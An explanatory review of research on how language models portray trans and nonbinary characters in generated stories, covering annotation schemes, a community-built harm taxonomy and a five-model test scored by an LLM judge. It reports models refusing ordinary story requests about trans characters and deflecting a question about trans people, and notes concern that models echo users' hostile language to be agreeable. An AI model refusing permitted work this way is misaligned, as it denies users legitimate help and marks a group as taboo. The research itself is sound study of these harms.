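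When a sentence allowing reclaimed language was added to the policy of another moderation system, ShieldGemma, its F1 for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the change also made the system more lenient towards derogatory posts, so it was no better at distinguishing them from reclaimed language. A study that used detectors like these to find dehumanising stories could wrongly count stories in which trans characters joke with their friends using reclaimed language.

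### What to ask about generated text

A chatbot has no gender, so it can't be an insider, although its characters can. Annotators would therefore need to record whether a degrading phrase comes from the narrator, a trans character or a villain, and whether the story presents it approvingly. They would also need to see the prompt, because a half-machine character means something different if the user asked for a story about cyborgs.

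The questions about images have rough equivalents for stories:

| Question about an image | Possible question about a story |
|---|---|
| Is there a person? | Is the trans character a participant in the story, or only a topic? |
| Is the face visible? | Does the character have particular tastes, thoughts and feelings? |
| Is it photorealistic? | Is the character partly an animal, a machine or an imaginary being? |
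| Is there nudity? | Does the story describe the character's body or sex life when the plot doesn't need it? |
| Are there flags or symbols? | Does the story keep returning to the character's gender? |

At least one question, who makes the important decisions in the character's life, has no counterpart in the image study. Annotators should also answer all of these questions for matching stories about cis characters, ideally without knowing whether a character is trans or cis. Identity words could be removed from the stories, as *Unequal Voices* did with generated texts before asking people to guess whether the person described was queer.

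The guidelines by Deligianni and colleagues are a good model for writing such questions. They explain common sexist beliefs from the psychological literature, including two about trans women: seeing them as more masculine because of their sex at birth, and hypersexualising them while denying that they are real women. Annotators judge what a text says rather than what its author intended. This suits generated text particularly well, since asking what a language model intended would not help annotators label its output.

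Three annotators used these guidelines, with two labelling each Reddit post, and reached a κ of 0.68. An earlier scheme that Deligianni and colleagues criticise reached 0.484, and only 0.145 for personal attacks. The higher agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the theory caused the improvement. The two teams labelled different posts and calculated agreement differently. About 43% of the posts in the newer set were misogynistic, compared with about 10% in the older one, and agreement coefficients tend to be lower for rare labels. The newer team also left out the first week, when the annotators were still learning. A fair test would have similar annotators apply both schemes to the same posts.

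Deligianni and colleagues ran that comparison with three language models, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen2. On the new posts, the models matched the human labels better with the new guidelines than with the old ones, as expected, because the annotators had used the new guidelines. Even with the new guidelines, F1 averaged over the two labels was only 0.57 to 0.60. These models would label subtle sexism poorly, and probably subtle dehumanisation too.

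### Who should label, and what their disagreements mean

Anyone can be trained to record whether a story mentions surgery, but judging whether it reduces someone to their surgery is harder, and the choice of annotators matters for that judgement. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the LGBTQ+ community rated content targeting LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than annotators from inside it did. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), agreement between LGBTQ+ and other annotators on comments about LGBTQ+ news was only 0.449 (κ). Yet more than half of the hate speech datasets reviewed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) come with no information about who labelled them.

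Trans and nonbinary people should therefore make the harder judgements about how they are portrayed, but hiring a couple of them won't be enough to settle those judgements. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked small groups from the targeted communities to label slurs without training. Their study produced the 300 posts and labels that Chance and Chang later used. For the slur against gay people, agreement (alpha) was 0.27 on whether a use was derogatory and 0.07 on what kind of reclamation it was, if any. Such low agreement also makes the detectors' results harder to interpret, because no system can closely match a majority label that the annotators barely agree on.

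Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is information about how communities understand language, not error. That is clearly true of some of it. Their interviews suggest that people's personal histories with a word affect how they read it. Carelessness is also a poor explanation for the disagreement in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments. Each annotator applied a fairly stable standard, repeating their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average when they saw a comment again. But the standards differed between annotators. In one group of three who labelled the same comments, the share they called sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%.

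Other disagreements have more to do with error or missing context. In the study by Chance and colleagues, one annotator took a tweet about a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. More context might have resolved that disagreement, but it would help less with the dispute among annotators of generated stories over whether inspirational tales about trans people are harmful. Those annotators could understand a story in the same way and still object to different things.

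Researchers can reduce disagreement by making the rules stricter, as Dorn and colleagues did. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes such prescriptive guidelines, which aim for one shared interpretation, from descriptive ones, which aim to record the range of opinion. A majority label makes sense under prescriptive guidelines, but under descriptive ones it discards the range of opinion they are meant to record. A study of generated stories needs both strict rules for labelling features such as animal comparisons and an open question asking trans readers whether the story is dehumanising, with every answer published.

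It would also need many stories. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about gender-based abuse online, has a label for objectification and dehumanisation. In about 1,000 texts per language, its annotators settled on that label 28 times in Arabic, 20 times in Swahili and only 4 times in French. With so few French cases, changing the label on one text would alter the rate by a quarter.

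## A harm taxonomy made with trans and nonbinary people, and other ways to classify the same output

How often annotators label a story "dehumanisation" depends partly on what other labels they have. If they can also choose "stereotype" or "misunderstood term", they will give those labels to some stories that another study would count as dehumanising. An ordered list of harms like this is called a harm taxonomy. Ungless and colleagues made one with trans and nonbinary people for *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, the 2025 paper that records the half-machine demiman. The taxonomy is the core of a toolkit that developers can use to check their models.

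### How the researchers built the list

The team first looked for problems themselves by reading earlier research, browsing a Reddit forum to see how trans people used chatbots, and trying prompts on Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT (4o mini), which newer models have since replaced. When they asked for five plots for a play about a transgender person called Alex, all five related to his identity, but when the prompt left out the word "transgender", none focused on it. One model refused to write a story about two transgender women because it was not supposed to generate sexually suggestive responses. Another response introduced a character as "Sarah, formerly known as Steve", needlessly revealing her former name, or deadname.

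The researchers also searched WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for prompts on trans topics. They estimate that about 20% of these prompts were malicious or sexually explicit. The estimate is rough because it comes from a quick classification by Gemini and some search terms were ambiguous, such as "FFS", which can mean facial feminisation surgery or a common expletive. Other users asked for travel advice, a song or a sermon.

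The next step was a survey of trans and nonbinary adults in the United States. The paper's main text gives a total of 120 respondents, but its appendix reports that 110 people completed the first part and 104 of them the second. A recruitment firm found the respondents, with quotas of at least 25% each for trans women, trans men and nonbinary people, and at least 40% for people who were not white. The first part asked about bad experiences that respondents had had with language models or could imagine having, and included a chatbot they could try while answering.

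Their answers added 13 harms to the list, but only 13 of the 110 respondents were sure they'd had a bad experience of this kind, and only 31 had seen any generated text about trans topics. The survey is therefore better evidence of what trans people expect to go wrong than of how often these harms occur.

In the second part, respondents considered how models should behave in difficult cases. If a user was clearly reclaiming a slur, 69 of the 104 respondents thought the model should probably or definitely repeat it where relevant. If the user's meaning was unclear, only 27 thought so. A simple ban on slurs would therefore go against what most respondents wanted in the first case.

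Finally, the researchers held five online workshops with a total of 20 trans and nonbinary experts from North America, who also worked in areas such as advocacy, research and support services. Each group listed harmful behaviours, discussed their possible consequences and sorted them into categories. This produced five partial taxonomies, which the researchers merged. They recognised that their own beliefs could override the experts' at this stage, and say they kept returning to the transcripts to prevent this. A stronger check would be for someone outside the team to merge the same five versions and compare the results.

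The new taxonomy takes its main headings from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, in which Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms they found under five headings. They kept the number small because they expected their readers to include developers who knew little about the subject. Using the same headings makes the new taxonomy easier to compare with others, but it also means that its structure comes from academic literature rather than from the trans people who supplied its contents. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their review left out the work of community advocates and mostly reflects a Eurocentric outlook.

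### The five headings and their contents

| Heading | What it covers | Subcategories in the trans and nonbinary taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms | Portrayals that reinforce unjust social hierarchies | Demeaning trans and nonbinary identities; erasing them; reinforcing reductive gender categories; stereotyping the community; centring cisgender perspectives |
| Interpersonal harms | Damage to relations between people or communities | Risks to physical safety; risks to mental wellbeing |
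| Quality-of-service harms | Worse performance for some groups | Poorer responses on trans topics; failures to handle the community's own language; failures in languages other than English |
| Social system harms | Large-scale effects on society | Misinformation; cultural harms; political and civic harms |
| Allocative harms | Unequal access to resources and opportunities | Limited access to services; financial or material harms |

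More than half of the harmful behaviours in the full taxonomy are representational. Under this heading, Ungless and colleagues kept four of Shelby and colleagues' six subcategories and added "centring cisgender perspectives", which covers text that presents trans people in the way a cisgender audience might expect or prefer.

None of the 15 subcategories is called dehumanisation. The portrayals closest to it fall under two of the five headings, representational harms and social system harms.

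The paper's examples of demeaning behaviour are about how models respond to contempt from users. When the researchers typed "Tell me something about trannies", one model replied that it was not comfortable discussing transgender people. The reply made trans people sound like the problem and did not mention the slur. The experts also worried that models would copy users' hostile language because developers train them to be agreeable.

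In the stereotyping category, participants complained that trans characters are usually thin and white. The harm is that other trans people are left out, such as the fat, rich, Asian, Indigenous and disabled trans people one respondent listed. The characters who do appear are not stripped of any human quality.

The subcategory on cisgender perspectives includes stories that focus too heavily on a character's identity, transition or suffering. One expert wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying". The subcategory also includes "inspiration porn", a phrase borrowed from disability activists, which here means admiring trans people just for living despite who they are. Another expert said the expectation to be inspiring left no room to be imperfect. Even though the portrayal is flattering, a character who is only brave has little of the individuality that Haslam associates with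 human nature.

Pathologising, or treating being trans as a disorder, comes under political and civic harms, a subcategory of social system harms. The researchers put it there because medical gatekeepers can restrict what trans people do with their own bodies. A story in which doctors make every decision about a passive trans patient would probably belong in the same subcategory, although critics of medicine would call it dehumanising.

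Cultural harms, also under the social system heading, include presenting all trans people as alike. Ungless and colleagues distinguish this from stereotyping because the characters may resemble each other in a way that matches no common belief. If every trans character is a cheerful baker, for example, the output is repetitive but doesn't repeat a known stereotype. Haslam's mechanistic dehumanisation also includes seeing people as interchangeable, so this behaviour may be closer to dehumanisation than most of the behaviours listed as representational harms.

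Adding up the counts for these subcategories would not give a count of dehumanisation, because each also includes behaviour that does not deny anyone's humanity. A researcher would have to reread the individual texts to identify which ones are dehumanising.

### What the experts wanted fixed first

Each expert chose three behaviours for developers to address first. The 13 highest-priority behaviours fall into four themes. Models should contradict harmful input, and they should include trans people who are not white or Western. They should avoid misinformation, especially unsafe medical advice. They should also not help to turn trans identities into a political weapon by repeating propaganda, pathologising trans people or presenting their rights as a matter for debate.

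This list includes pathologising but does not name half-human or inspirational characters. That is understandable, since the experts were choosing the greatest threats to the community, and a story about a cyborg probably won't injure someone the way bad advice about hormones can.

The ranking is also coarse, because twenty people with three votes each had only 60 votes to spread over a long list. One or two votes could change a behaviour's priority. If each workshop voted only on the behaviours it had discussed, a serious harm raised in only one group could have received few votes for that reason alone. The list is a reasonable guide to where to start, but a low-priority behaviour may still be harmful.

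### Harm in one response and harm across many

Ungless and colleagues label behaviours as pointwise or distributional. A pointwise harm is visible in a single response. Hate speech is the clearest example, and they consider any amount of it unacceptable. A distributional harm appears only across many responses, so an individual user might never notice it. For example, there is nothing wrong with one thin trans character, but a model that almost never generates fat trans characters gives a false picture of who trans people are.

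Evaluators can assess a pointwise harm by counting the responses that contain it. For a distributional harm, they must also decide what the distribution should be. Suppose 30 of 100 generated trans characters are not white. That falls short of the 40% minimum in the researchers' survey quotas, which they based on data about trans people in the United States. For stories set in India, 30% would be far too low. The researchers leave the choice of distribution to evaluators.

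Some behaviours can be judged by a counterfactual comparison. If a model refuses more requests about trans characters than identical requests about cis ones, the difference is the problem. This doesn't work for stories about transition, because cis characters rarely transition. In the survey, 59 of the 104 respondents said that transition should be the focus of stories about trans characters less than half the time, and only five said more than half. These answers set an upper limit on how often such stories should focus on transition, but they don't provide a target.

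The survey results are less clear on suffering. Forty-seven respondents wanted stories about trans people to mention discrimination, poverty or homelessness as often as stories about other people do, 41 wanted them mentioned more often to reflect real life, and 16 wanted them mentioned less often. These answers are compatible with the complaint that models dwell on suffering, since a story can mention that a trans woman lost her flat because of a hostile landlord and still be mainly about her chess career. A count of stories that mention discrimination therefore can't show whether a model is doing badly. Annotators have to judge whether each story is mainly about the suffering.

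Dehumanisation can do harm through a single output or through a pattern across many. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), a different paper from Sunipa Dev's survey of nonbinary people, argues that a dehumanising remark can hurt someone the moment they see it, while the effects of stereotyping and erasure are clearer across many outputs. That is true of open comparisons with animals or machines, but less true of infra-humanisation, the subtle form in which people attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to outsiders. One story about a trans character who never feels remorse isn't evidence of dehumanisation, but a thousand such stories would be if the cis characters generated alongside them did feel it.

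### One half-machine character under several schemes

The demiman story shows how much the choice of taxonomy matters. ChatGPT, using the outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo, set it in a future where humans and robots live side by side. The demiman, also called Alex, is half human and half machine. He is a robotics scientist, and both humans and robots discriminate against him because of his mixed nature.

Ungless and colleagues recorded this as a failure to recognise trans and nonbinary people's language, since the model may have taken "demiman" to mean "half-man". Their label describes the likely cause, which is useful to a developer trying to fix the problem, but it doesn't record that the output made a nonbinary character only half human. For simplicity, the researchers also place each behaviour under only one main heading, so they couldn't add a second label under another.

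Shelby and colleagues have no separate category for dehumanisation either. They discuss it under "demeaning social groups", where one of their examples is image-tagging software that confuses people with animals. In the definition they use, demeaning a group means casting it as lower in status and less deserving of respect. Alex has a respectable job and the story appears to sympathise with him, so an annotator could reasonably decide the label doesn't fit.

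Dev and colleagues treat dehumanisation as a separate harm from stereotyping, disparagement, erasure and poor quality of service. They define it as casting a group as outsiders and erasing signs of shared humanity, such as emotion, agency and intelligence. Their checks include whether the language associates a group with non-human life or implies that its members are subhuman. They wrote these checks to classify tests of bias, 43 of which they labelled, so applying them to a story goes slightly beyond their intended use.

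They also distinguish stereotypes from general insults. A stereotype has to be well known in a particular culture, and it usually stops making sense if another group's name replaces the original. "They are the worst kind of people" works for any group, so it is disparagement. By this standard, the half-machine body is not a stereotype, because people don't commonly believe that demimen are robots. Alex's isolation is closer to one, since rejection is a familiar theme in stories about trans people. The same few lines can therefore receive a different label for each feature.

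*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory from the philosophy of language to separate what a text does from the effects it has. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. The paper defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a text does, and reserves the word "harm" for effects in the world, above all the strengthening of an unjust social hierarchy.

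This distinction makes annotation easier, because annotators can see whether a text compares a group to machines. Researchers would have to study readers to find out whether the text lowered anyone's respect for nonbinary people.

Corvi and colleagues argue that such a text strengthens the hierarchy as soon as a model generates it, because repeating these portrayals sustains hierarchies. This is plausible for millions of stories that people read, but much less so for a single story that nobody reads. Annotators can use the labels without settling this question, because the labels describe only the text and not its effects.

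Dehumanising is one of several forms of demeaning in this scheme. It includes equating a group with children, animals, diseases or inanimate objects, and it can target an individual, but only because that person belongs to a group. Whether the demiman story qualifies therefore depends mainly on whether Alex is half machine because Alex is a demiman. The story seems to use "demiman" to mean someone who is half machine, which makes it a claim about what demimen are. The label "dehumanising" would be harder to justify for a cyborg character who happened to be a demiman.

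The taxonomy lists praise for a group's bravery "in the face of so much adversity" as a form of demeaning, because it reduces people to one admirable trait. But a footnote in the same paper gives inspiration porn as an example of stereotyping, so two annotators who both follow the paper could classify an inspirational trans character differently.

A more recent scheme uses fill-in-the-blank templates. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could turn a vague concept into a detailed definition for use in measurement. OpenAI's o3 wrote two definitions of hate-based rhetoric. The first, written from a single prompt, includes the template "portrays [PROTECTED_CLASS] as [SUBHUMAN_REFERENCE]", which o3 based on Haslam's theory. The subhuman reference can be an animal, vermin, a disease or filth, a demon or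 monster, or an object or machine.

That seems to fit Alex well, but the last option covers only machines "lacking agency", and Alex has a career. o3 also wrote the second definition, for the same concept, by playing several roles in turn, including a researcher and a panel of experts. This version limits dehumanisation to comparisons with animals, vermin or disease, so a half-machine character doesn't count.

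| Scheme | Likely label for the half-machine demiman | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ungless and colleagues | Failure to recognise the community's language | The label leaves out how the story portrays him |
| Shelby and colleagues | Demeaning a social group | The story seems sympathetic to him |
| Dev and colleagues | Dehumanisation | The checks are for tests of bias, not stories |
| Corvi and colleagues | Demeaning, by dehumanising | The story may be about Alex and not demimen in general |
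| Agarwal and colleagues, single prompt | Possibly dehumanisation | He has agency |
| Agarwal and colleagues, several roles | No dehumanisation | The definition may be too narrow |

An expert on hateful content, who co-wrote the paper, gave both of o3's definitions 1 out of 5 for clarity, and gave the same score to a third that the researchers had adapted from an existing human-made scheme. One obvious fault in the single-prompt version is that an example of dehumanisation compares gay people to cancer, but the list of groups to which that template applies omits sexual orientation. Two newer language models still reached agreement (κ) of 0.59 to 0.68 when they used the three definitions to label 2,000 social media posts. Models can apply an unclear definition fairly consistently, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the definition is good.

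The human-made scheme fits generated text poorly for a different reason. It counts some language as an attack on dignity only if the annotator can confidently assess the speaker's intent.

Llama Guard, Meta's model for screening chatbot conversations, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, each have their own hate category. Both judge responses individually, so they are suited to pointwise harms, which are visible in a single response. They could catch a story that calls trans people vermin, but not a tendency to kill off trans characters, because one such death doesn't break a rule. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their scheme and leave distributions across responses to future work.

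Annotators could first record the story's features, for example that the demiman is part machine, has a job and is rejected by others. Other researchers could then apply whichever taxonomy they prefer without labelling the story again.

### What community authorship adds, and its limits

People outside the community might well have left some of these behaviours off the list. Participants saw a refusal to discuss trans people as a form of erasure that makes trans people seem taboo, though a developer could easily see it as cautious. They also objected to inspirational stories, which contain no insult and would pass most checks for hate.

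Most of the researchers, including Ungless, are trans or nonbinary. All six worked at Google during the project, Ungless as a student researcher, and Google's models were among the five on which they later tested the taxonomy. Their ties to Google are a good reason for outsiders to repeat the work, but they don't invalidate the list, which is unflattering to the industry. Some survey respondents also raised concerns about privacy, lost jobs and damage to the environment. The researchers excluded these because they were studying only the content of responses. They admit that developers might ignore such concerns as a result, and say they intend to return to them.

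The sample was varied but not fully representative. The researchers wanted at least 21% of survey respondents to be 45 or older, but only about 17% were. Fifteen of the 20 experts were under 35. People who work in advocacy may also worry more about politics than other trans people do, which could have skewed the priorities because only the experts voted on them.

The fact that participants were paid is a weaker objection. Survey respondents received $55 and experts $750 for a three-hour workshop, which the researchers considered appropriate for their time and expertise. Without payment, the workshops would have favoured people who could afford to work unpaid. Payment also did not make survey respondents enthusiastic about language models, since only six of the 110 thought the models were currently having a net positive effect on the community.

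A more serious limit is that the taxonomy covers only English and the United States. The experts warned that models leave out gender traditions outside the West, and one, who is Two-Spirit, stressed that culture can be part of a person's gender. The taxonomy lists these failures, but people who face them in other languages did not help write it. Ungless and colleagues agree that this needs urgent attention. Until someone does that work, a model that scores well on the taxonomy could still fail trans people in most of the world.

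The taxonomy's aim is equity, which the researchers define as promoting the interests of marginalised people, rather than equal treatment for everyone. Blocking all slurs for all users would treat everyone equally, but it would stop trans people from using words they have reclaimed. Critics could object that aiming for equity makes the taxonomy partisan and gives evaluators no neutral standard. The researchers answer that every test of bias assumes some ideal behaviour, usually without stating it, and that they stated theirs after asking the people affected.

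That answer is convincing for fictional characters, because trans people are the ones who have to live with the portrayal. It is less complete for political questions, in which other people also have a stake. Respondents also did not always want special treatment. When a prompt doesn't mention gender identity, 80 of the 104 thought trans characters should appear as often as trans people do in the population, while 22 wanted more and two wanted fewer.

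Agarwal and colleagues had o3 simulate a panel of eleven experts, including a "community advocate" who raised systematic misgendering. The simulated moderator kept the denial of people's identity as one of the main forms of hate, but none of the seven templates in the final definition is devoted to it. Agarwal and colleagues say that such a panel can't replace real experts or affected communities.

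Real experts can also say when their advice will go out of date. One of the 20 told Ungless and colleagues that they would probably need to talk again in a year, because the community's language keeps changing. The paper was published in July 2025, so by that estimate the list is already due for revision.

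## Five models tested on story prompts

Ungless and colleagues applied their taxonomy to stories and other creative text from five models to show how developers could use it. They call this a "toy example", and it covers only seven of the harmful behaviours in the taxonomy. The models, all long outdated, were GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OLMo 2, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

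### How the researchers built the prompts

The researchers wanted prompts from real users, so they searched 100,000 WildChat conversations for short ones about writing and characters. They picked 36 that were easy to adapt. Many are odd, such as one about a man who wore dental braces for 20 years and another about a princess who turns into a muscular warrior at midnight. The researchers kept some sexually suggestive prompts to see whether trans terms would make the output more sexual or lead to more refusals. They report on refusals but give no results for sexualisation.

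The researchers replaced one mention of a character in each template with each of 27 identity phrases. Six phrases used "trans" or "transgender", 15 used terms that they classed as nonbinary, three used "cisgender", and three were just "man", "woman" and "person". Some of the nonbinary terms are rare. For example, only one survey respondent had listed "demiman" as their gender. The paper's main text mentions 36 identities, but the appendix shows that 36 is the number of templates. Multiplying 36 by 27 gives 972 prompts, or 4,860 responses from the five models.

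Only the identity phrase changes, so the responses allow a counterfactual comparison, but the cisgender prompts are an imperfect baseline. The researchers changed all the pronouns to "they", which is an unusual way to refer to a cisgender man. GPT-3.5 also generated two poems that treated "cisgender" as a trans identity, including one in which people "embraced their new gender". The prompts with plain terms avoid the confusion over "cisgender" but still use "they".

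### The half-human characters

The stories closest to open dehumanisation came from prompts containing the word "demiman". GPT-3.5 wrote a story about Alex, a half-machine scientist, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one about a demon, a human-animal hybrid and a satyr. In Haslam's terms, GPT-3.5's story resembles mechanistic dehumanisation and Gemini's resembles the animalistic form.

The suspected misreading of "demiman" as "half-man" would also explain the Gemini story. A satyr is half man and half goat, so both models' characters are half human, though they share no particular insult. Gemini 1.5 Flash made a similar mistake when it wrote about a "maverick" instead of "maverique", a gender that is neither male nor female.

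Ungless and colleagues classify all of these responses as failures to recognise the community's language, but that shouldn't rule out also labelling the portrayal as dehumanising. A human author who sincerely believed that demimen were cyborgs would deserve some forgiveness, but the story would still portray demimen as half machine. Shelby and colleagues likewise count it as demeaning when image-tagging software confuses people with animals, though nobody thinks the software meant to insult anyone. Requiring intent would make even less sense for language models, because no generated text could then be dehumanising.

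The cause matters for predicting what else a model will generate. Stories about a "trans man" should contain more half-human characters than stories about a "man" if the problem is a broader association between trans people and the non-human, but not if the problem is an unfamiliar word. Annotators could record the portrayal first and leave the cause to a later experiment.

The templates complicate this further, because one asks for a film plot about a man taken by a robot, and others involve aliens or people who shed their skin. Ungless and colleagues don't say which prompt led to Alex's story. If it was the robot prompt, the robots came from the user, but the model added the half-machine body. They also don't say how many of the "demiman" responses had half-human characters, because they noticed these examples while preparing the data and did not count them. Each model was given only 36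 "demiman" prompts, so one person could read all 180 responses in a day or two and compare them with the responses for "person".

### Healers and chrysalises

The researchers also noticed that responses about Two-Spirit people often had rural settings. When the template about dental braces featured a Two-Spirit person, GPT-3.5 wrote that the character visited the "village healer" and learned that they needed braces. In GPT-3.5's output, the word "healer" appeared only in responses to Two-Spirit prompts. In the other models' output, it was at least about ten times as likely to appear in those responses as in others. One Gemini 1.5 Pro response warned against romantic clichés about Indigenous people, then suggested a line in which a Two-Spirit character has seen spirits who speak of "old things".

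Portraying Two-Spirit people as healers or visionaries is a stereotype because it confines them to traditional practices and leaves them out of modern life. But a healer or visionary can still be a full human character, so "dehumanising" would be too strong a label for either word alone.

The other word was "chrysalis", the stage between caterpillar and butterfly. Both Gemini models used it only in responses to trans and nonbinary prompts, as the name of a dance routine, a lingerie shop and an alien planet, or as a metaphor for change. The researchers see it as a cliché about trans people emerging in their final form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also often used the word, including in 8 of the 27 responses to one template, but used it for cisgender characters too.

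The evidence for "healer" is much stronger than the evidence for "chrysalis". Only 3 of the 27 phrases are Two-Spirit, so if a model used "healer" three times at random, the probability that all three uses would fall in Two-Spirit responses is (3/27)³, or 1 in 729. But 21 of the 27 phrases are trans or nonbinary, so five random uses of "chrysalis" would all fall in those responses about 28% of the time, or (21/27)⁵. These counts are only examples, because the researchers don't report how often either word appeared. Claude's repeated use of "chrysalis" for one template also shows that the uses are not independent, so it would help to know how many separate templates produced each word.

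### Using a model as the judge

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge responses for the seven behaviours. They gave it one response at a time, with the name of a behaviour, a definition, an example and "pointers", or signs to look for. The model had to answer in one word whether the response was an example of the behaviour, and then justify its answer. Because a language model generates text in order, the justification could not improve the answer.

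The researchers needed several attempts to word the judge's instructions. The taxonomy's phrase "inspiration porn" made the judge look for disability, so they replaced it with "inspirational content", which they defined as treating a person or group as inspirational because of their identity. They also tried ChatGPT as a judge but abandoned it because it flagged too many harmless responses.

A more serious problem is that the definition of "focus on negative experiences" doesn't match the pointers given to the judge. The definition covers text whose main focus is on negative experiences directly tied to a character's gender identity, but the pointers are to look for any mention of discrimination, isolation or distress. A story about a trans woman's chess career that mentions one hostile landlord fits the pointers but not the definition.

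The definition also makes the comparison with cisgender characters uneven. A judge could easily assume that a trans man in a story is lonely because he is trans, but a reader has little reason to connect a cisgender man's loneliness with his gender. Two stories with equal suffering could therefore receive different labels. A fairer test would remove the identity words and ask the judge how much the character suffers, whatever the cause.

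Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged its own output. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models often favour their own text. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no obvious sign of this, since it found some of the strongest evidence of bias in its own responses. But none of the seven questions covered whether the characters were human, so the judge had no way to record that Alex was half machine, though it might have flagged his story for his isolation.

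### What the judge found

The researchers tested whether the rates of three behaviours differed between the identity groups. Most of the tests were chi-squared tests on four groups: transgender, nonbinary, explicitly cisgender and plain terms. These tests don't show how large the differences are. The researchers then checked which groups had more flagged responses than expected.

| Model | Negative experiences | Inspirational content | Refusal |
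|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | χ² = 16.6, p < 0.001 | χ² = 23.8, p < 0.001 | χ² = 12.0, p = 0.007 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | χ² = 25.8, p < 0.001 | Not significant | No difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | χ² = 22.9, p < 0.001 | Not significant | Not significant |
| OLMo 2 | p = 0.019 (Fisher's exact test) | χ² = 30.0, p < 0.001 | Not significant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No difference reported | Not significant | Not significant |

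Four of the five models focused on negative experiences more often when the character was trans or nonbinary. For OLMo 2, the expected counts in the cisgender groups were too small for a chi-squared test, so the researchers combined the groups and used Fisher's exact test. The uneven definition probably exaggerates these differences but is unlikely to fully explain them, because Claude's responses went through the same judge and didn't show the pattern. The pattern also fits complaints about ChatGPT from trans and nonbinary readers in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*.

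GPT-3.5 and OLMo 2 also generated more inspirational content about trans and nonbinary people. A simpler method, counting words related to inspiration and bravery, partly confirmed this. GPT-3.5 was about 1.5 times as likely to use these words for trans and nonbinary characters as for others. OLMo 2 was about 1.75 times as likely to use them for transgender characters, but showed no such difference for nonbinary ones. The other three models showed no skew towards trans or nonbinary characters. Word counts don't depend on Gemini's judgement, but they can't be used to distinguish a character described as brave for being trans from one described as brave for fighting a dragon.

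The same two models therefore produced both too much suffering and too much admiration, which makes sense because inspirational stories often need a hardship to overcome.

Only GPT-3.5 refused significantly more often for some identities, and the increase was for transgender characters, not nonbinary ones. Some of the templates were sexually suggestive. If the refusals were concentrated in those, the word "transgender" may have made a borderline request look more sexual. If GPT-3.5 also refused harmless prompts, such as one about a trans person with braces, it was treating trans people themselves as an unsuitable subject.

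The researchers did not compare how often responses about trans and cisgender characters focused on transition, since cisgender characters rarely transition. The two Gemini models had the highest rates, with transition as the main focus of around 20% of their responses about transgender characters. Ungless and colleagues point out that this is well within the "less than half the time" that most survey respondents wanted.

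That standard is too lenient for these prompts because respondents were thinking about creative content on trans people in general, some of which should obviously be about transition. Here the user had asked about dental braces, a crash landing or the power to stop time. The prompt about a princess who changes at midnight is a natural fit for a story about transition, and the models wrote a few such responses to it for cisgender characters too. For most of the other prompts, one story in five being about transition is a lot.

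All five models, including Claude, focused on gender identity in more than 10% of their responses about trans and nonbinary people, and the Gemini models again had the highest rates. Among the responses that mentioned body size, the researchers found almost no fat trans characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have produced only one who was clearly not thin, although it advised users that trans bodies vary. But the researchers didn't check the cisgender characters, who may have been just as thin.

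### How far to trust the labels

The researchers checked the judge by labelling some responses themselves. For each combination of model and behaviour, they drew about 20 responses, roughly half of which the judge had flagged. With five models and seven behaviours, that makes about 700 labels, or 2% of the judge's total. Two researchers labelled each response, and a third broke ties.

They then calculated the judge's precision, recall and F1, treating the human labels as correct. Dorn and colleagues used the same scores for detectors. The table gives the F1 scores.

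| Behaviour | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative experiences | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Inspirational content | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Focus on transition | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Focus on identity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Body size | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
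| Race or ethnicity | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

These F1 scores are weighted averages, which can overstate how well the judge performs. The researchers calculated one score for "yes" labels and one for "no" labels, then averaged the two, weighting each by the number of responses people had given that label. If nearly all the correct answers are "no", the average barely reflects whether the judge's "yes" labels are right.

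The judge's failure on race and ethnicity is a good example. For Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses, its average precision was 0.91, but its precision for "yes" labels was only 0.22. The published scores fit a sample of 17 responses in which the judge flagged nine, two of them correctly, and was right about all eight that it did not flag. People would then have labelled two responses "yes" and 15 "no", which gives

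average precision = (2 × 0.22 + 15 × 1.00) / 17 ≈ 0.91

even though seven of the nine flags were wrong. The judge had counted elves, dwarves and orcs as ethnic groups, and treated nationality as ethnicity. The researchers noticed the problem and advise against using this method for race or ethnicity.

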